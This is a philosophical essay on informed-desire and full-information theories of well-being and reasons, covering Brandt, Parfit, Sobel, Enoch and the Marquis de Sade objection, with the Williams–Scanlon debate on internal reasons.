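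According to Shemmer, Rosati thinks such a woman might protest that the informed person is "not really her". Rosati allows that the informed self could have authority without being the same person in the ordinary sense, if its standpoint addressed the concerns that had led the woman to seek a wider view. Her deeper worry is that becoming fully informed would change someone so much that she might acquire traits nobody should trust. A woman who had lived thousands of lives might have become callous, for example.

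Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) makes the same point. He found it hard to see how the motives of a counterpart so different from a person, even motives on that person's behalf, could be relevant to the person's good. Full-information accounts are attractive because they base a person's good on both her own desires and how well she understands the facts, but in his view they cannot do justice to both ideas. The more she would have to learn, the less the resulting desires seem to be hers. Robert Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, describes the underlying intuition that the goals used to judge a life must not be completely alien to those of the person living it.

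Sarch (2010) examines Rosati's five arguments for her premise that something can be intrinsically good for a person only if that person is capable of caring about it, and concludes that none of them succeeds. If he is right, the blunt woman's indifference does not show that empathy would do her no good. But this reply is awkward for most defenders of perfect-knowledge accounts. Railton adopted his account partly because he thought a person's good must connect with what that person would find compelling. Without that connection, objectivism becomes much more attractive.

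Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, offers a better reply to Rosati's complaint that full-information accounts identify people with their current motivations, and so cannot properly address the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu answers that people's ideals are among their motivations. If the blunt woman wishes she were kinder, she already has a reason to listen to an informed self who is kinder. But if she is proud of her bluntness and has no such ideal, Rosati's objection still applies.

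### Settling for a partial ranking

The easiest way to handle conflicting informed selves is to count only what they agree on. One life is then better for Nadia than another if and only if every acceptable informed version of her would prefer it for her. Where they disagree, neither life is better, though the two need not be equal. The farm and the city are unranked, but both are better for her than a clerical job that scores 3 for calm and 1 for excitement, because the job's overall score is only 2.2 in one order and 1.8 in the other. The improved farm is better than the plain farm. This rule leads to no contradiction and doesn't require anyone to choose an order. It can also cover Susan at different ages and Velleman's different ways of becoming informed.

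A partial ranking might be more accurate than a complete one. We would be suspicious of a definition of baldness that gave a definite answer for every head, and perhaps some choices between lives also have no better option. But Nadia's two lives are very different, unlike borderline cases of baldness, which look alike. People also most want to know what is good for them when they face a choice like hers.

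It is also hard to say which informed selves should count. A defender can exclude those with false memories or faulty reasoning. But to exclude a version of Nadia because living as an addict has given her bad desires, the defender would need a standard for bad desires, which the definition was supposed to provide. If every version counts, including one that starts from Nadia at age five, the versions may agree on very little.

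More seriously, the partial ranking solves the problem of disagreement among informed selves, but it doesn't help if there are no informed selves. If Sobel and Rosati are right that nobody could be acquainted with all the relevant lives, then no acceptable informed Nadia exists. It is then trivially true that every acceptable informed Nadia prefers the farm, and just as trivially true that every one of them prefers the city.

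Campbell tries to keep a nearly complete ranking by having the informed self judge which life felt more satisfying from the inside, rather than which life it wants. He expects all informed judges to agree because the satisfaction was already there in the experience. In each comparison, the more satisfying life gets two points, or each life gets one if the judge cannot tell them apart. If X is indistinguishable from Y, and Y from Z, but X is clearly more satisfying than Z, then X scores 3, Y scores 2 and Z scores 1.

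Oddly, X and Y would have tied under this method if Z had been left out of the comparison. Campbell can accept that because he treats the scores as evidence of how satisfying the lives are, not as what makes them satisfying. The larger problem is that he no longer has an account of what is good for a person overall. He admits that a serial killer's life might be the most satisfying one open to someone whose informed self would not want it at all. His method therefore produces agreement about satisfaction, which is only one of the things an informed person might care about.

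### Settling for less information

Other philosophers keep the appeal to informed desires but give up the demand for complete knowledge. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts on which a person knows everything about her options. Rosati might accept an account that required only what the person is capable of knowing, and she writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. In 2009, Sobel still regarded informed-desire accounts of well-being as the most plausible available, although he did not claim to have answered all the objections.

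Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, explicitly rejects the full-knowledge requirement. He distinguishes informed preferences, which people can form from accurate information and careful judgement, from the ideal preferences they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He calls the ideal version of the theory "extreme (and untenable)" and treats the criticisms by Sobel, Rosati and Loeb as objections to that version alone. In his own version, informed preferences can rest on incomplete information and be partly inconsistent, and how much information a person needs can vary with the choice.

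Fumagalli deals with the remaining conflicts by drawing on the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. On their approach, one option is unambiguously better than another if people never choose the second when the first is available. If people's choices vary with features of the setting irrelevant to their welfare, it is indeterminate which option is better for them, unless some of the choices are demonstrable mistakes. For example, someone may offer different amounts for the same thing depending on how a seller presents it. An economist can then report a minimum and a maximum instead of a single true value. Fumagalli acknowledges that the method yields little when inconsistencies are widespread, but he thinks they rarely are.

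He may well be right about choices like shopping and saving, which much of this economic research is about. In those cases it is reasonable to treat the order or wording of the options as irrelevant to a person's welfare. The order in which Nadia tries two ways of life is less clearly irrelevant, because it would affect what she cares about as well as what she chooses.

Requiring less information removes several difficulties. Nobody has to live thousands of lives, so the amnesia procedure and its risks disappear. The informed person also stays recognisably the same person, which answers most of Rosati's worry about authority. But it matters how the information is limited. Limiting it to whatever bears on the choice is enough for Lonnie, who needs only a few medical facts. It doesn't help Nadia, because what it would be like to live on the island for forty years bears directly on her choice.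 Her informed self avoids living there only if the information is limited to what she could actually find out.

Suppose she talks to farmers and doctors, spends a fortnight in June with each, and ends up preferring the farm. Fumagalli could reasonably count this as an informed preference. But suppose also that she would come to hate the island winters, and that no visit or conversation could have revealed this to her beforehand. If her informed preference determines what is good for her, the farm is good for her anyway, which is hard to believe. If the farm is bad for her because she would not have wanted it had she known what the winters would be like, her good depends on knowledge she could not have had, and we again need an informed self who knows what it is like to live there.

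## Does full knowledge show which desires are rational?

Suppose that every version of Nadia who knew everything relevant wanted the farm. It would not follow that wanting the farm was rational. She might learn from the facts that the farm was worth wanting, or the facts might merely cause her to want it, as a drug could. Whether facts can do more than cause an intrinsic desire depends on whether such a desire can be mistaken.

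### Hume on reason and desire

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume thought desires cannot be contrary to truth or reason. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but he held that desires are "original existences" that represent nothing. Hume allowed that people might loosely call a desire unreasonable if it rests on "the supposition of the existence of objects, which do not really exist", or if the person acting on it chooses means that will not achieve the end.

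Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, illustrates this with a man who wants to wear a garlic necklace because he believes in vampires. The belief is at fault, and without it the desire has no support. But this kind of criticism works only on desires that depend on beliefs. If the man simply liked wearing garlic, learning that there are no vampires would be irrelevant. Hume accepted the consequences and wrote that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched is not going against reason.

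Derek Parfit objected in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that reasoning concerns more than beliefs, because there are reasons for acting as well as for believing. Hubin agrees that this refutes Hume's argument. A gambler may know that each spin of a wheel is independent of the last, care only about winning, and still bet as if black were due. His bet is irrational even though he has no false belief, so something can be contrary to reason without representing anything.

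Hubin still defends Hume's conclusion. The gambler goes wrong by the standard of his own aim, so his case gives no grounds for criticising the aim itself. On the view Hubin calls neo-Humean, people can criticise an intrinsic desire for getting in the way of their other desires. A desire to watch the late show every night may be irrational in this sense if it leaves someone too tired for work that matters more to them. The desire still gives them some reason to watch, though other desires may outweigh it.

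### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt tried to show that we can criticise intrinsic desires using facts and logic, without relying on value judgements. He proposed testing desires through a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt took the idea from therapies that change people's behaviour partly by confronting them with facts, and kept only the facts and the logic.

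Brandt thought the test could work because of how people acquire many of their desires. In his summary of a later paper, in Fehige and Wessels's *Preferences* (1998), he says that conditioning leads people to want the kinds of things that have accompanied pleasant experiences. Hunger and thirst are different, because chemical imbalances in the body produce them. The associations behind a conditioned desire may have been misleading, because the person may have generalised from an abnormal case, overlooked unpleasant facts, failed to notice differences between similar things or absorbed a teacher's suggestions.

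Brandt treats aversions in the same way as desires. For example, a dog bit Clara when she was four, and she has disliked having dogs near her ever since. She does not believe that most dogs bite, so she has no false belief to correct. To apply the test, we first collect the available information that bears on her aversion. This includes the facts that the dog that bit her was injured and that none of the hundreds she has met since has hurt her. She then has to picture these facts repeatedly, as vividly as possible, at a suitable moment, such as when a spaniel approaches.

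Brandt rules out rewarding Clara for progress, calling her fear silly, teaching her to relax or relying on the therapist's prestige, so that any change must come from the information. Her aversion is irrational if this treatment would remove it, and rational otherwise. A new fondness for dogs would also be rational if the treatment would produce it. Clara doesn't have to undergo the treatment, because the test concerns what would happen if she did.

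Brandt used the results to define rational action. An action is rational "to a first approximation" if the person would have done it with their actual desires and the best beliefs they could have. It is fully rational only if their desires would also pass the test. He also proposed that philosophers replace "good" with "rationally desired", which he thought would let them make every important point without value words.

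Oddly, the test counts a desire as rational if it is too fixed for facts to change. Brandt acknowledged that people learn some desires so firmly at an early age that nothing would remove them, and wrote, "By my definition these qualify as rational." A worse bite might therefore have made Clara's aversion rational just by making it permanent. Sennett describes an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family, his job and his friends. If he already appreciates all the facts and they make no difference, his desire to drink is rational by Brandt's definition. The same would be true of Geuss's gin drinker.

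Sennett suggests that Brandt could have used three categories instead of two. Desires that the treatment would create or strengthen would be rational, those it would weaken would be irrational, and those it would leave unchanged would be neither. This is more plausible, since the alcoholic's desire to drink would no longer count as rational just because the treatment wouldn't change it, but it also means that Brandt can't criticize him.

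Brandt was explicit that only the psychological effect counts. In a passage that *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* quotes, he calls a desire irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure "would actually diminish it". The chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that this test confuses conditioning with deliberation, and so separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones. The objection seems right about Clara. Her life would be easier without her aversion, but she could lose it without discovering any mistake in it.

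### When facts spoil a dinner

Brandt's test also rules out desires that seem to have nothing wrong with them. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard described someone who looks forward to dinner with friends but might lose all appetite for it after vividly picturing the digestion going on inside everyone at the table. The picture is accurate, but it hardly gives him a reason to stay at home, and if he keeps his mind on the conversation he will have a good evening.

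Velleman objected in 1988 that facts can affect desires only when someone represents them, and that the same fact may have more effect as a picture than as a sentence. A film of the digestive tract might put the diner off his meal, while a diagram would not. If his desire would survive one accurate presentation and not another, the facts alone do not determine whether it counts as rational. Brandt settles which presentation to use by requiring the most vivid one, but he would still have to explain why vividness should decide what is rational.

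Hubin argues that Brandt asks whether a desire *would* survive the facts, when the question that matters is whether it *should*. Suppose an investor wants to buy shares in a company called Megamotors, and learning that the price is about to collapse would end her desire. It should end, because she wants the shares only to make money. Now suppose a man wants tripe for dinner, but a vivid awareness of where tripe comes from would make him too squeamish to eat it. Or suppose he wants to spend his life with someone, but would not want to if he knew every thought that person had ever had. Hubin sees no reason for the man to give up either desire, given that he will never have these facts vividly in mind.

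Desires that the treatment would produce raise the same problem. If thinking hard about tripe would give the man a positive desire to avoid it, this possible desire is no reason for him to avoid it tonight. Facts might even affect his brain and give him a bizarre desire unrelated to anything he had been thinking about.

Other cases only seem to support Brandt. A woman who wants pleasure might start wanting to skydive once she learns how much she would enjoy it. Hubin replies that she already had a reason to skydive, because it was a means to the pleasure she wanted, and that the treatment would only make her aware of that reason.

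Brandt limits the test to relevant information, so a defender might say that facts about digestion are not relevant to dinner. But they are relevant if "relevant" means that the information would affect the desire. If it means instead that the information bears on whether dinner is worth wanting, we need a standard of what is worth wanting before we can run the test, and Brandt designed the test to avoid relying on one.

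Brandt did offer reasons for caring about the results. Most people prefer to have desires that can withstand the facts and feel some discomfort when theirs cannot, and irrational desires tend to make people less happy. Clara, for example, may miss much of her friends' company because of their dogs. He admitted that this argument has no force for anyone who does not mind the discomfort and is uninterested in happiness. A neo-Humean can accept the whole argument, since it bases the reason for having rational desires on other things that people already want.

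### The grass counter and the man who ignores Tuesdays

It is easy to say when an instrumental desire should remain once a person knows all the facts, but much harder to say when an intrinsic desire should. Rawls imagines a man who is not confused about anything and knows how other people spend their time, but still wants to count blades of grass. Rawls accepts that counting them is the man's good.

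Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, made this verdict harder to accept. In his version, the man knows he could make great progress in a useful branch of applied mathematics but still prefers counting grass. Parfit thought we might be unable to believe that counting grass would be better for him. If so, we may have to follow Sidgwick in limiting what people can rationally desire. According to Parfit, this was why Sidgwick stopped defining a person's good as what the person would want if fully informed, and appealed instead to what the person would want if their desires were in harmony with reason.

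A defender could reply that no real person is like the grass counter, and that what real people would want if they knew the facts is always something we could accept as good for them. Parfit considered this reply inadequate. Anyone who admits that the grass counter's informed preference could be bad for him has given up the claim that informed preference is what makes things good. Informed preference would then be, at most, a reliable sign of what is good for people as they actually are.

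Others have defended Rawls's verdict. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) argues that the grass counter's life lacks excellence, which is different from well-being, and that keeping him from his lawns might well harm him. Heathwood may be right about what is good for the grass counter, but this leaves open whether the desire is rational.

The philosopher Richard Norman argued that some desires cannot provide reasons because they make no sense. Using Elizabeth Anscombe's example, he claimed that wanting a saucer of mud is unintelligible unless the person can say what is desirable about it, such as its smell. Hubin replies that this confuses two kinds of understanding. We may be unable to sympathise with a woman who wants to hold a saucer of mud, but we can easily understand why someone with that desire picks one up. If "unintelligible" means that she can give no further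 reason for her desire, then every intrinsic desire is unintelligible, including the desire to avoid pain.

Parfit's example of an irrational attitude is a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He knows that pain on a Tuesday hurts as much as on any other day, and when Tuesday comes he minds it like anyone else. But on Monday he would rather have agony on Tuesday than slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit wrote, "Preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational." The man's preference is arbitrary because the day on which the agony falls gives him no reason to prefer it.

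Rawls and Parfit therefore treat apparently arbitrary attitudes differently. Rawls kept his definition and accepted what it implied about the grass counter. Parfit thought an attitude could be irrational even if it rested on no mistake about the facts. Their questions differed somewhat, since Rawls was defining a person's good and Parfit was asking what it is rational to care about. But if Parfit is right about Tuesdays, a person with full knowledge could still have irrational desires.

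Hubin replies that things are arbitrary only from some point of view. The fact that a pain is mine and not yours may be arbitrary from a moral point of view, but not from the point of view of my own interests. To show that the man is irrational, Parfit would have to identify a point of view that reason requires everyone to adopt, and show that treating Tuesdays differently is arbitrary from there. Demanding a reason for the man's indifference does not help either. If he answered that Tuesdays were special in some way, his attitude would depend on that belief and would no longer be intrinsic. Ordinary people cannot give a further reason for disliking pain on Wednesdays either. Sharon Street has since defended the view that such a person could be perfectly coherent.

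Hubin is right that intrinsic desires do not rest on further reasons, but the Tuesday man, unlike the grass counter, has a further problem. Suppose he has a mildly painful operation booked for Wednesday. On Monday he pays £10 to swap it for an agonising one on Tuesday. When he wakes on Tuesday he minds the coming agony, so he pays another £10 to swap back. He now has his original appointment and is £20 poorer.

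A neo-Humean can criticise him for this, because he wants to keep his money, but the criticism is only about means. If he foresees on Monday that he will change his mind, he can save his £20 by leaving the appointment alone, without caring any more about Tuesday's pain than he did before. If the clinic allows no changes on the day, he keeps the second £10 but suffers the agony, and on Monday this prospect does not bother him. Full knowledge would include exactly how much he will mind on Tuesday, but it may not make him mind now.

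### Why prefer informed desires at all?

If full knowledge cannot show that a desire is rational, subjectivists need some other reason to prefer informed desires to actual ones. Enoch argues in "Why Idealize?" (2005) that they have none, using a comparison with a watch. If a watch's reading somehow determined the correct time, then "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading", and new batteries would be pointless. Subjectivists believe that desires make things good for people, so improving the conditions in which desires form looks equally pointless.

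According to Sobel, this leaves subjectivists with a dilemma. A theory based on actual desires has a natural rationale but gives hopeless answers in cases like the cherry pie. Using informed desires instead gives better answers, but only someone who believes in independent facts about value can explain why information should matter.

Enoch considered several replies that subjectivists might make. One is that informed desires simply give the right answers. He thought a theory needed more support than this, because many possible theories could be made to fit the same cases. Another reply, following Lewis, appeals to ordinary practice, since people do trust their desires more after imagining something fully. Enoch answered that people do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent truths about value that imagination helps them find.

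He conceded that subjectivists could keep the practice and drop the assumption if they admitted that they were revising ordinary thought. This is a substantial concession because, as Sobel points out, Brandt, Railton, Lewis and Williams had all presented their theories as roughly this kind of revision.

Sobel's main answer is that information gives the informed self an accurate impression of each option, which does not require any facts about value. He also doubts that anyone adopted the informed-desire account to rig the results. Critics often complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want, and a philosopher who had chosen the answers in advance would be unlikely to pick a procedure whose results are so hard to predict.

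Sobel also disputes the other half of the dilemma. Enoch thought subjectivists should start from actual desires because their guiding idea is that a person's good must not be alien to that person. Sobel replies that visitors to a town ask local people where to eat, and it would be strange for a visitor to refuse to ask because the resulting desires might be alien to him. Actual desires can be alienating too, as when an addict hates his own craving. Enoch defended his view in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

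Sobel's answer explains why an informed desire should have more authority than a misinformed one, and it handles some cases better than Brandt's test does. A subjectivist who follows Sobel can ignore what goes on in the diners' stomachs, because it is not part of what the evening would be like for any of them. The tripe case is less clear, because being a cow's stomach lining is part of what tripe is.

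But an accurate desire is not necessarily a rational one. The grass counter knows precisely what counting grass is like, so his desire has as much authority as Sobel's argument can give any desire. Sobel mentions a bolder argument that would link accuracy to rationality. On this argument, reason's task is to discover what is true, so desires that a person forms in the light of all the facts are influenced by reason as far as they can be. He sets it aside as further from what subjectivists have had in mind. Gibbard's dinner is also a problem for this argument, because true beliefs there influence a desire without giving any reason to change it.

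### Do Humeans rely on a principle of rational desire?

Jian (2020), in *Misinformation, subjectivism, and the rational criticizability of desire*, accepts Sobel's answer only for what Jian calls liking-based subjectivism, on which things are good for people because of what they would enjoy or find rewarding. On this view, a misinformed desire is a poor guide because the real thing may disappoint. On motivation-based subjectivism, which Jian considers the orthodox Humean view of reasons for action, people have reasons because of what they are committed to bringing about. Accurate information about what the result will be like matters less on this view. For example, if a pregnant woman is determined to become a full-time mother whether or not she enjoys it, Jian thinks her commitment could still give her some reason to do so.

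Sobel's answer does not cover a further kind of misinformation. In the late sixteenth century, European explorers wanted to discover El Dorado, a golden kingdom in South America. Jian supposes that they knew just what finding it would be like and would have loved it. Their desire was genuine, but the kingdom did not exist. Similarly, someone may sincerely want, for its own sake, to fetch the glass of gin in front of him when the glass contains petrol.

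Jian argues that these desires are defective because they are infeasible. Humeans think of practical rationality as the ability to fulfil one's desires. Choosing ineffective means is a failure of that ability, and Jian argues that pursuing an end that does not exist is the same kind of failure. Just as a false belief is defective because beliefs aim at truth, a desire with no real chance of changing the world is defective because desires aim to change it.

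This is close to the first of Hume's two cases, except that Jian blames the desire rather than the false belief. If Jian is right, Humeans who reject misinformed intrinsic desires are already relying on a rational principle that people's ends must be at least minimally feasible. They could no longer claim that reason places no limits on the content of desires.

A Humean might be able to explain the El Dorado case without this principle. Hubin discusses someone who wants to prove a mathematical statement that, unknown to anyone, has no proof. It can be rational for her to try, given what she believes, but given the facts she has no reason to, because nothing she could do would lead to a proof. Likewise, no voyage would have led to El Dorado, so the explorers had no reason to sail. We can say this without finding fault with their desire.

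Jian considers a similar mathematician and suggests that her attempt looks rational partly because a proof would be so valuable and partly because she does not know that it is infeasible. Jian would also accept calling infeasibility some other kind of defect if "irrational" seems too strong. But Hubin's explanation assumes only that reasons for action require some means to the end, which Humeans already accept.

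Even if Jian's principle is correct, it does not exclude the desires that troubled Parfit, because people can satisfy them. Lawns are easy to find, the Tuesday man can book his operation for a Tuesday, and a cruel person can usually find someone to hurt.

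## What is the Marquis de Sade objection?

A cruel man who knew everything would be a harder case for a perfect-knowledge account than the grass counter, because he would get what he wanted at other people's expense. The Marquis de Sade objection uses such a man as a counterexample:

1. An agent's true interests are whatever the agent would want with perfect knowledge.
2. Someone could have perfect knowledge and still want to torture other people for its own sake.
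3. Torturing other people would then be among that person's true interests.
4. Torturing other people cannot be among anyone's true interests.
5. So the definition in step 1 is false.

Step 1 is a conceptual premise that defines true interests. Step 2 is a psychological premise about which desires a person could keep while knowing all the facts. Step 4 is an evaluative premise. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 and contradicts step 4, so anyone who accepts steps 2 and 4 has to give up the definition in step 1.

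The words "for its own sake" are essential. If a man tortured people only because he thought they deserved it, or to relieve his boredom, better information might show him that they were innocent or that there were better cures for boredom. The objection does not require a real person with an intrinsic desire to torture, because if step 1 is meant as an account of what true interests are, one possible counterexample is enough to refute it.

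The desire must also fit with the man's other wants. Someone who enjoyed cruelty but cared more about staying out of prison might, on balance, have an interest in restraining himself. The objection is therefore strongest when the man can escape punishment and does not much mind being hated.

The advice model has the same problem. An informed Sade who loved cruelty might well want his less informed self to love it too. If the actual Sade still felt guilty about hurting people, his informed self might even want him to stop feeling guilty.

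### Where the example comes from

The origin of the example is not established. Geuss's *The Idea of a Critical Theory* is a natural guess, since it sets out the perfect-knowledge approach.

In The New York Review of Books, Skinner identified a closely related gap in Geuss's discussion, which does not mention the kind of reason that Nagel and Hollis defend, one that does not depend on desire. Sade might have a reason of this kind to stop torturing people. Skinner found Habermas inconsistent on the point. Habermas sometimes considered a pure "interest of reason", which might give Sade such a reason whatever he wanted. But when Habermas compared critical theory with psychoanalysis, he seemed to require that people's real interests eventually coincide with their considered desires. Only this second position is open to the objection.

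Geuss (2019), in *Professor Benhabib and Jürgen Habermas*, recalled that his book had aimed partly to explore the idea of people pursuing, or failing to pursue, their real interests. He complained that some readers thought he had dogmatically asserted that these interests exist independently of how agents construct them. The simplest answer to the Sade objection is that cruelty is against Sade's real interests whatever he thinks or wants, but this seems to rely on the kind of independent interests that Geuss denied having asserted.

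### The man and his characters

The life of the historical Sade (1740–1814) is poor evidence that a settled wish to torture people can survive full reflection. He was a French nobleman and army officer who spent much of his adult life in prisons and asylums. In 1768 Rose Keller, a widow who had been begging in Paris, told the authorities that he had locked her in his house, tied her down and whipped her. He replied that she was a prostitute who had agreed to it, and denied tying her down. In 1772 a court in Marseilles sentenced him to death in his absence for sodomy and poisoning, after he gave a woman drugged sweets and she became critically ill. Biographers still disagree about how cruel he was. He wrote contrite letters from prison and asked for a priest, and during the Terror the revolutionaries jailed him for being too moderate.

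The libertines in his novels fit the objection much better, because they defend cruelty at length. *The Enigma of the Will* (Roche, 2009) describes a scene in *Juliette* in which Saint-Fond advises the heroine on the pleasures of torturing a girl. Besides physical enjoyment, he promises her an intellectual happiness from comparing her fate with the victim's. The torturer can think, "I am not such as they, and therefore I am their better." This pleasure depends on knowing that the victim is suffering. More accurate knowledge of her pain might well soften someone who had hurt her thoughtlessly, but it could increase Saint-Fond's enjoyment.

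The libertines also claim to understand nature and themselves. They see volcanic eruptions as confirmation that the world consists of endless, meaningless destruction, and they want to take part in that destruction. Another character in *Juliette*, Delbène, holds that people must analyse their sensations as well as have them. The novels recommend what Roche calls a doctrine of apathy. On this doctrine, guilt prevents people from enjoying the greatest pleasures, which are criminal, and the remedy is to repeat the crime until the discomfort disappears.

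This makes Sade an apt example, because perfect-knowledge accounts assume that reflection frees people from error and shows them what they really want. The libertines agree, and say that cruelty remains once the errors are gone. Thomas Hobbes, by contrast, denied that anyone desires cruelty for its own sake, which would make step 2 false. Roche thinks Sade improved on Hobbes by recognising that people can do evil without being irrational.

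But we have only these characters' word that they are well informed. Roche points out that they call the taste for cruelty universal and also treat it as a mark of rare refinement. They reject free will when they want to escape moral responsibility, yet they assume that people can train their imaginations as they choose. The novels therefore show at most that someone can reflect a great deal and still be cruel. To get from Saint-Fond to the Sade case, a philosopher has to imagine that he is still cruel after all his mistakes have been corrected.

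### Cruel desires and arbitrary desires

The Sade objection is about what the informed person wants, however he came to want it. A different complaint is that informed desires are arbitrary. This might mean that no reason supports them, as with the man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays, or that they depend on accidents, such as the order in which Nadia tries out the farm and the city.

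A desire can be arbitrary without being objectionable in the way Sade's is. The grass counter cannot give a reason for his hobby, but he harms nobody. Someone who wants to relieve suffering for its own sake may also be unable to give a further reason, and her compassion may come from a lucky childhood, but nobody would use her as a counterexample to a perfect-knowledge account.

Suppose that full knowledge made everyone a sadist, no matter what they had wanted before or in what order they had learned the facts. Informed desires would no longer depend on accidents of upbringing, but the Sade objection would be even stronger, because the account would imply that torturing others is in everyone's true interests. So the objection would survive even if philosophers solved the problem of conflicting informed selves. Suppose we count only what all of Sade's informed selves agree on. If they are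 all cruel, the account still implies that cruelty is in his true interests. If one of them is kind, the rule implies only that neither the cruel life nor the kind one is better for him.

### Does the objection refute a definition of what is right?

The evaluative premise, step 4, depends on what the account defines. If the account defines what is morally right for a person as whatever that person would want with full knowledge, step 4 is the claim that torturing people for its own sake is morally wrong. The objection is then very strong, because hardly anyone would give up that claim to save a definition.

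However, few defenders of informed desire have held such a view. Harsanyi and Railton, for example, both took the victims into account. Harsanyi excluded sadistic preferences when he added up a society's preferences, and Railton judged moral rightness from a point of view that considers everyone's interests.

The objection may be more awkward for critical theorists. Sade's libertines could describe guilt as self-imposed coercion, and their doctrine of apathy as emancipation from it. A critical theorist who disagrees needs to explain why guilt about torture differs from the beliefs that keep workers subordinate. It is not enough to say that Sade would want his guilt back if he knew more, because in the Sade case he would not.

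### Is the cruel life bad for Sade himself?

If the account defines well-being, step 4 has to say that torturing people cannot be good for the torturer. This is much less obvious, and it is easy to accept for the wrong reason. Most people are horrified by torture because of what happens to the victims, which doesn't settle whether it is good for the torturer. Someone who hated Sade and wanted him to have a miserable life would hardly be pleased to learn that he had got everything he wanted.

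Philosophers disagree about how far to trust this reaction. Heathwood argues that base desires, like the other supposedly defective desires, either aren't defective or are defective in a way that a desire theory of well-being can accommodate. Objectivists who think kindness is part of a good life would accept step 4, but they had already rejected the definition on other grounds.

### Does Sade have a reason to stop?

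Suppose a philosopher agrees that torture is wrong whatever Sade wants, and uses informed desire only to define reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) describes a conflict among three claims that makes this difficult:

- Some actions are wrong for anyone, whatever they desire.
- If an action is wrong for someone, that person has a reason not to do it.
- People have a reason to do something only if it would serve some desire of theirs.

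The encyclopedia's example is Hitler, who did wrong in ordering genocide even if the order served some of his desires and frustrated none. By the second claim, he had a reason not to give the order because it was wrong, but by the third he had no reason because it frustrated none of his desires. Moral relativists and those who think all moral claims are false reject the first claim. Philippa Foot rejected the second, so she could say that an action was wrong even if the person doing it had no reason to refrain. Many philosophers reject the third.

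Replacing actual desires with informed ones removes the conflict only if full information would give everyone the same relevant desires. Michael Smith thinks it would, provided that people also resolved the conflicts among their own desires. Richard Joyce accepts Smith's theory of reasons but thinks that the desires people would end up with depend on the ones they start with. If Joyce is right, a man who started with Sade's desires might never acquire one that gave him a reason to stop acting on them.

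Bernard Williams defended a view close to the third claim. In *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame* (1995), he summarised it as "there are only internal reasons for action". As Brunero explains in *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, this means that a man has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from his existing motivations. Williams counted loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction as motivations, along with desires. He also thought that deliberation could help someone decide how much weight to give conflicting motivations, as well as find means to an end.

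Williams's best-known example is a man who treats his wife badly. A critic tells him that he has a reason to be nicer to her, and he answers that he really does not care. The example works only if the man has no motive from which he could reason his way to being nicer, such as a little love for her, a wish to think of himself as decent or a wish for a quiet life. Williams supposes that the man has no such motive and concludes that he therefore has no reason to be nicer to his wife.

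Williams thought critics could call the man selfish or brutal, and could say that things would be better if he were nicer. He denied only that they could truthfully add that the man had a reason to change. In his view, people who make this further claim may really mean that it is desirable for the man to change, or that they themselves have reason to want him to.

Williams's conclusion about the husband is milder than what a perfect-knowledge account of reasons would imply about Sade. Williams's official claim gives only a necessary condition for having a reason, so it implies that the husband has no reason to be kind, but not that he has a reason to be cruel. An account that equates a person's reasons with what he would want if fully informed also implies that Sade has a reason to torture people. Someone could find Williams's conclusion tolerable and still reject this one.

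T. M. Scanlon replied to Williams in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He agreed that we can call the husband cruel and inconsiderate, but asked what these words mean. Calling the husband inconsiderate seems to imply that he fails to respond as he should to certain considerations, such as his wife's unhappiness. If this failure is a deficiency in him, then her unhappiness must already be a reason for him, since otherwise he would not have missed anything.

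A defender of Williams can answer that not every deficiency is a failure to see one's own reasons. A man with no sense of humour lacks something, but that doesn't mean he has a reason to laugh at jokes that could never amuse him. Similarly, "cruel" might describe the husband's character and how other people have reason to treat him, without implying that he has a reason to act differently. Scanlon's argument still has some force, because "inconsiderate" seems to describe the husband's failure to consider something he ought to have considered. Williams needs to explain that "ought" without conceding that the husband had a reason to consider it.

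Brunero gives a further argument for Scanlon's side. A thorough doctor prescribes a drug to a patient who turns out to have an extremely rare allergy to it. Nobody should blame her, because she could not have known. Now suppose she knows about the allergy but prescribes the drug anyway, because withholding it would serve none of her desires. She is plainly open to blame, since simply not caring does not get her "off the hook", as Brunero puts it.

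Brunero uses these cases against Julia Markovits, who argues that reasons for action depend on what people already desire, much as most reasons for belief depend on what they already believe. Ignorance can excuse the doctor, which helps explain why her reasons for belief might depend on the information she has, but no parallel explanation shows why her reasons for action would depend on what she cares about. The same contrast applies to Sade, since perfect knowledge removes ignorance as an excuse and leaves only his indifference.

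Williams could still be right if an independent argument showed that reasons depend on motivation, and we would then have to accept the unwelcome result about the husband. Alan Goldman offers such an argument. He claims that just as beliefs aim at truth, actions aim to satisfy the desires that prompt them, and that reasons indicate how to succeed. Brunero tests this against a time he kicked his garage door in frustration. If success means satisfying the desire that prompted the action, the kick was a complete success, and walking away would have been no better. Sade's tortures would also be as successful as any act of kindness by that standard.

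Goldman replies that rational agents try first to satisfy their deepest desires, and the kick may fail to do that because it hurts. But Brunero doubts that someone kicking a door is trying to satisfy his desires as a whole. Even if Goldman's reply works, it would not give Sade a reason to stop as long as cruelty is among his deepest desires.

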